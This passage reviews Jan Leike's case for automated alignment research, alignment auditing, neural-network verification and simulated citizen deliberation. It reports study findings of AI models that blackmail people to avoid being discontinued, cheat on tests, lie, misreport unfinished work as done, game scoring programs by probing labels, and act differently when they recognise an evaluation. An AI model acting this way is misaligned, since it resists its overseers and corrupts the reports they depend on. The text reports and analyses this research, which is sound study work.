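By January 2026 Leike thought the automated alignment researcher was "in sight." *Alignment is not solved* begins with his worries from a year before. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and the early results were bad. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and its o3 often lied. Most of the models Leike lists would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception, though Anthropic removed most of it before release. These signs led to the worried internal memo of 2025, which Leike now says "didn’t age well."

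Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people. The agent tries to make that model misbehave, and a separate judge model scores the transcript. On this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched it. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

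A model could score well on an alignment test by recognizing that it is being tested. Anthropic found that one dataset made Opus 4.5 much more aware of evaluations and removed that dataset. The final model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good behavior, removing the dataset should have made the scores worse, so this is evidence for Leike's view, though from only one model. Leike also found the simplicity of the fixes encouraging. Some extra training data and prompts reduced blackmail and similar behavior to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

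Leike's evidence on research ability is more modest. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview. Alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the smaller team with the tools would produce as much as the full team without them, the tools make each person about 11–33% more productive, far below the factors of 100 or 1,000 that Leike discussed in 2023.

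Leike also reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, such as automated alignment research, which lack a clear way to score the result. He expects to work around this by giving models the parts of the field with measurable results, such as weak-to-strong generalization and auditing scores. For the rest, models could try many things, and people would then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones.

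A commenter under the post pointed out a weakness in this plan. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Having those copies replicate a result averages out only the errors they don't share. All research also depends on small judgments throughout, from what to plot to which pattern deserves attention, so people can't isolate the fuzzy parts and check them separately.

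Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), called Leike's plan the best hope but said it assumes that current alignment is deep rather than shallow, and that there is a "golden middle" of AI systems simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful superalignment research. The auditing results provide little evidence about either assumption, since they measure behavior in situations that people can still understand.

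Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described a wider shift toward optimism. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer noted that even a 5% chance would be enormous, and that researchers had not yet faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people. Leike had written much the same, so he and Transformer differed mostly in emphasis.

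### A more worried colleague

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agreed that current models are mostly well aligned and that automating alignment research is a very good plan. But he found recent success less reassuring, because people can still understand what models do, and the misaligned models found so far state their bad reasoning openly, which has made them easy to catch.

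Hubinger worried most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and might produce an agent that pretends to be aligned to keep its goals. Companies had done little of it, so the good results of 2025 are weak evidence about its effects. Hubinger also expected people to be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive, because automation is gradual. Aligning the automated researcher may also require solving some of those problems.

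In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed even the claim about current models. He reported that in heavy use on difficult projects, Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, often oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, or cheated without saying so. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that failed work had succeeded.

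Opus 4.5 did best of Anthropic's models in Leike's audits. The two accounts are compatible if audits catch blackmail and open deception but miss work that only looks finished. Greenblatt acknowledged that his own usage was unusual, and gave about a 70% chance that the problems he saw would shrink greatly within a year. He expected them to last longest on tasks that are very hard to check, which are the tasks where an automated alignment researcher would need the most trust.

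### AI agents that do alignment research

Two experiments from 2026 tested the idea directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike co-wrote, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods and had closed 23% of the performance gap on a chat dataset. The agents closed 97% of it in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

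The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct labels. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict. This is an example of the best-of-many problem, since even an exact score became less reliable once the agents searched for its weaknesses.

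The best chat method also worked on math and code, while another worked on math but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

The second experiment addressed ordinary misbehavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best method closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For each problem, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, which makes simple cheating a less likely explanation.

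Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On average, the agents beat the best human ideas after six hours. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing scores, while the people could not. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs, but any cheating the monitors missed would remain in the results.

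These experiments are evidence against the claim that an AI must be dangerous before it can do useful alignment research. They also support Leike's plan to begin with measurable problems. Neither experiment tests whether people can recognize good research without a score, and Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because they could use a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to determine what worked.

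### Agents and audits

According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's records on general research automation show that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Even if all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks and checking the results took no time, automating 46% of it would less than double researchers' output. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had required human intervention.

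OpenAI still shares Leike's goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the automated AI researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 could also do alignment research. The same system could speed up capabilities research, as Leike's critics warned in 2022, and OpenAI's figures don't show which kind of research benefits more.

Alignment also has to keep pace with what these agents can do. In March, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argued that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Developers had only partly solved dishonesty and cheating, and models were still far less reliable than high-stakes uses require.

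Alignment may also become harder for auditors to measure. Hubinger saw signs that models were getting better at telling when they are being evaluated. Leike judged that this awareness played a minor role, but he based this on Anthropic's models and wrote that he couldn't speak for other companies' models. If a future model almost always suspected it was being tested, auditors would have few cases where it didn't to use for comparison.

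## What would a complete solution require, and whose values would it serve?

An automated alignment researcher would eventually need a larger goal than building a better alignment researcher. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* describes two ways to keep all future AI systems aligned. In the first, alignment research always stays ahead of AI capabilities, so each new generation is aligned well enough not to overpower people. This requires either slowing capabilities research, which Leike expects to be prohibitively difficult, or devoting enough computing power to automated alignment research. In the second, researchers find one solution that works at any level of capability, and every developer adopts it.

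Leike expects the field to align AI one generation at a time until it discovers a permanent solution, but he doesn't know whether either is possible. Aligning each generation in turn has no end point, so small risks accumulate. If each generation had an independent 99% chance of going well, the chance that 50 in a row would go well is only about 60%. A permanent solution would avoid this, but developers could still refuse to use it, even if it were proven to work.

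The permanent solution has four parts: a formal theory of alignment, a process for eliciting human values, training methods that produce fully aligned systems, and tools for verifying the result. Most of the blog is about the third part, but with the less ambitious goal of building an automated alignment researcher.

### A theorem that nobody can state

The formal theory would define alignment with a person so precisely that a computer could check statements about it. It would have to cover tasks the person can't understand, allow for people's inconsistent and biased preferences, and extend to many people and many AI systems. It would also have to settle or avoid the question of which parts of a complex system count as the agent. Leike considers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the closest existing work. It models a person and a robot as players in a game with a shared payoff that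 only the person knows, so the robot has to learn the payoff from what the person does. This work meets few of Leike's requirements, and he wasn't sure how to approach the problem.

With such a theory, researchers could write "this system is fully aligned" as a theorem and try to prove it. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, the theorem would take up at least 175 gigabytes, because it has to include the model. The number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle. GPT-3 has room for 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, and each can be any of about 50,000, which gives

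50,000^2,048 ≈ 10^9,600

inputs of full length. Leike rounds this to 10^10,000. No computer could test them one by one, so a proof has to cover huge sets of inputs at once, including the random noise that makes up most of them.

Verification programs do this by taking a range for each input and calculating, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the value of each unit in the network. If every value in the final range is acceptable, the program has proved the property. But the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but a program that treats the units separately can only place it between −1 and 1. If the program splits the input range in half and checks each half, it gets −0.5 to 0.5. Better programs track how units depend on each other, but many still need to split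 ranges. Halving the ranges of five inputs makes 32 pieces to check, and halving those of 100 inputs makes about 10^30.

In 2022 the best methods could prove that imperceptible changes to a picture wouldn't change a small image classifier's answer. Verification is still an open problem, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The largest network in that contest had 138 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the one for classifying sentences had about 4,000. The contest also had trouble with rounding, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. A result very close to the limit can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

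AI can already help with this work. Two researchers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to create the second-place verifier in two months. AI systems also now prove difficult mathematical theorems in a form that computers can check. This skill could help with the last of Leike's four parts, where he thought the practical route might be to understand every neuron in a model and use that knowledge to write a much shorter proof.

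However, a prover needs a precise statement to prove. In the contest, people could supply one, for example that a label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Nobody can yet define alignment that precisely. Leike expected the specification to be learned from people's values, perhaps as another neural network, and to have faults. Even a flawless proof would then show only that the system satisfies a faulty account of what people want. AI could propose better definitions, but people would have to judge them without a score to guide them.

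### Whose preferences?

Even a perfect theory of alignment would leave open whose values to use. In 2022 OpenAI hired people on the internet to rank its models' answers, and on sensitive topics it weighted their ratings using demographic information. Leike called this only slightly better than the laziest possible method and listed nine criteria for a good one. He also suggested asking what process people could agree to if they didn't know when or where they would be born. Perhaps no process can meet every criterion perfectly. Kenneth Arrow proved a similar limit for ranked voting, but Leike points out that voting is still worthwhile.

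*A proposal for importing society's values* describes a process that developers could build soon. Leike distinguishes aligning an AI system with an individual, who may want it to adapt to their language and outlook, from aligning it with a group, which has to decide what people may use AI for and how it should behave by default. Aligning it with a group also requires finding out what the group wants, which isn't mainly a technical problem. Technology companies mostly made these decisions alone, and Leike feared that commercial incentives would determine them if nobody set up an alternative.

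Leike's alternative is to simulate a mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and decide. A real one can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take months, so it can't answer the millions of small questions that come up in training a chatbot. Leike offers the simulation as a cheap approximation for those questions and wants people to keep making the important decisions.

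### One disputed answer

Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT that would let users dispute an answer. A user might press it if they asked whether abortion is wrong and found the chatbot's reply that it has no opinion evasive. Developers would have to complete three steps before the button could work.

Staff first collect questions about values by picking out conversations that touch on sensitive topics, gray areas of the content policy or debatable default behavior. They leave out math problems and most factual questions, which people can answer without appealing to values.

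Next, people from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions while the developers record the discussions. Each participant writes a page or two about whatever shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics and moral beliefs. Leike preferred this to demographic data because people in the same demographic group often disagree. An AI assistant prepares a neutral briefing on the arguments and evidence, and the participants question it, debate each other and explain their decisions.

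The developers then train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background. The usual training score mostly measures whether the model predicted the exact wording, so it is a poor way to judge the result. Leike suggests asking participants how well the model represents them. The best and most expensive test is to hold real mini-publics and see whether they reach the same decisions as the simulated ones.

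In the fourth step, the user presses the button, and copies of the model with different backgrounds debate the chatbot's answer. The system combines their views into a verdict. The user can read the whole debate or join in. If the verdict is that the chatbot should have set out the main arguments on each side, the case can go to a human reviewer and then into the chatbot's training data. Leike estimated that, at 2023 prices, a dollar would pay for the equivalent of dozens of hours of human deliberation.

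### Counting the votes

The verdict can depend on how the system combines the participants' views. Suppose six of ten simulated participants mildly prefer that the chatbot stay silent, while four strongly want it to present the arguments.

The simulated participants could talk until they reach a compromise, perhaps one in which the chatbot presents the arguments and lets the user decide. AI may find compromises that people would miss. But some disputes may have no compromise, and developers who make the participants more willing to compromise also make them less like the people they represent.

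A ranked vote between the two options gives silence a 6–4 win. Leike notes that such votes tend to neglect minorities with strong views, a problem quadratic voting is meant to address. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spread over many questions, and casting *n* votes on one question costs *n*² credits. If the six each cast one vote for one credit and the four each cast three votes for nine credits, the minority wins 12–6 but has less to spend on later questions. Real voters would have a reason to trade votes, because nine votes cost one person 81 credits but cost nine people only nine credits in total if each casts one. A simulation can rule out such deals, but it must predict how strongly people feel as well as which side they take, and an error in either can reverse the result.

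### Leike's own assessment

Leike then compares the proposal with the criteria from the year before.

| Criterion | What the process needs | How the proposal does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Input from all of humanity, including minorities | Well; it can even simulate groups with no living members |
| Fairness | No favoring of elites or individuals | Depends on the backgrounds and the voting method |
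| Representation | Equal power for every person | Poorly, at least directly |
| Incentive alignment | Independence from any technology company or single country | Depends on who builds it |
| Legitimacy | Respect for existing rules and institutions | Poorly, since people don't really take part |
| Adaptability | Room for values to change | Well; developers can repeat the first three steps |
| Transparency | A process that anyone can inspect | Well, except where questions are private |
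| Simplicity | A process that most people can understand | Fairly; a small team could build it |
| Practicality | A process that doesn't take decades to set up | Well; a prototype was already feasible in 2023 |

The simplicity score is generous, because a system that a small team can build may still be one that most people can't understand. Leike judges representation more harshly. The people who record their deliberations in the second step have far more influence than anyone else, and the rest of humanity has to hope the model generalizes to them.

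The simulated mini-public's most serious weakness is legitimacy. In 2022, Leike considered asking a capable, aligned AI to work out what an ideal process would decide, but expected that most people wouldn't accept its answer as a legitimate substitute for the process. The mini-public is a modest version of the same idea. Leike also lists unclear responsibility among its drawbacks. No person makes the decision, although developers can read the debate and correct the system if the outcome is bad.

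### Whose values in the long run?

Leike presents the proposal as a concrete step toward coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as a goal for AI. Leike's simulation represents only the values people hold now, and developers would have to wait for people to change their minds before updating it. Making the simulated participants wiser might help, but people's values tend to change as they learn, and Leike leaves open how to improve the participants' reasoning without altering their values.

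In the long run, he would replace each simulated person with an AI system much smarter than that person but closely aligned with them. This would reduce the problem of aligning AI with society to aligning a superhuman AI with one person. The proposal can't replace a solution to the hard problem of alignment, because its final form requires one.

Scott Alexander, in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* (2025), discusses the proposal as one answer to whom a powerful AI should obey. Other candidates are its maker, the government and the moral law as the AI understands it. Alexander likes that Leike's version gives no organization unlimited power, and thinks it less likely to go wrong than letting the AI intuit morality. His main objection is that it would tie the entire future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025, who might not agree to let anyone update the system. He also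 expects trouble when a jury reaches a conclusion the company dislikes, for instance on trans people's pronouns. The company could handpick jurors to get the result it wants.

The first objection applies to an AI with final authority, which Leike's proposal doesn't grant. As long as people control the training, they can record new deliberations. The second objection applies from the start. Publishing the simulated debates wouldn't reveal the bias if it came from the company's choice of people to record.

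Another objection is that even a perfectly accurate simulation can't replace the act of deciding. Voters give the winner of an election the right to govern by voting, which a correct forecast can't do. People who deliberate also learn about the issue and have to answer their opponents, and neither happens when a model predicts their conclusions instead. This is a strong argument against simulated lawmaking, but a weaker one against simulated decisions about a chatbot's default answers, because the realistic alternative is usually that company staff set the policy. Even for that purpose, deliberation is only part of democracy, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out about AI laboratories' research on the subject. Leike's four steps don't include elections, parties or protest.

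Simulations can also support human judgment without deciding anything. A health official facing a new virus could have a model draft a debate on quarantine and travel rules within minutes, then ask the affected communities what the draft left out. A trainee could practice leading a discussion with simulated participants before leading one with real people. Errors matter less in these cases because people can correct them before anything depends on the result.

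Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), simulates only the voting. Members of a small group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements that might express their common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice method picks the winner. The members then criticize it, the system revises it, and they vote on the result. Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators. The initial statements gave majority and minority opinions proportionate weight, but the revised ones gave the minority too much. This design avoids much of the legitimacy problem, since real people supply the opinions and can reject the outcome. But it takes about 15 minutes of their time per question, so it can't settle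 millions of disputes.

### Simulated and real deliberation compared

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the result with six language models. For each model they created 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents, had them read summaries of both sides, and let them debate in groups of six.

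Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% initially favored resuming construction. The share was 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Initial support among the simulated citizens ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After debating, most of them favored halting construction in all six models. The models had learned how the real panel decided, but hiding the plant's name didn't bring any model's results much closer to the panel's.

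Leike warned that simulating people who change their minds would be difficult. In related tests on other policy questions, 35–50% of the simulated citizens changed sides during a debate. But in five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when members couldn't see what the others had written. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore didn't depend on the other participants.

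Richer backgrounds didn't help either. One model's answers differed from national surveys by an average of 30 percentage points when it was given only age, sex, education and region, and by 31 when it was given a full life story. This is discouraging for Leike's one- or two-page biographies, though the life stories were synthetic and real people might mention what shaped their opinions. More importantly, Jang and colleagues used models without special training, whereas Leike would train them on recorded deliberations. Their debates were also much thinner than the real event, which included experts and moderators. The experiment shows that prompting a general-purpose model isn't enough, but it doesn't test Leike's full procedure.

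It does cast doubt on two of the safeguards he proposed. One is to let people read the debates and check that the participants represent them well. But the simulated participants were respectful and gave many reasons, and debates in which nobody changed sides scored about as well for quality as the others, so a reader couldn't have told from a good transcript that the result was wrong. The other safeguard is to vary the mix of participants and see whether the verdict holds. On six of seven questions, groups ended close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly split. This would pass Leike's check, yet on five of the seven questions the real population's view lay outside the range of the groups' final views. Comparison with real people exposed the error, but checking a simulated mini-public this way requires convening a real one.
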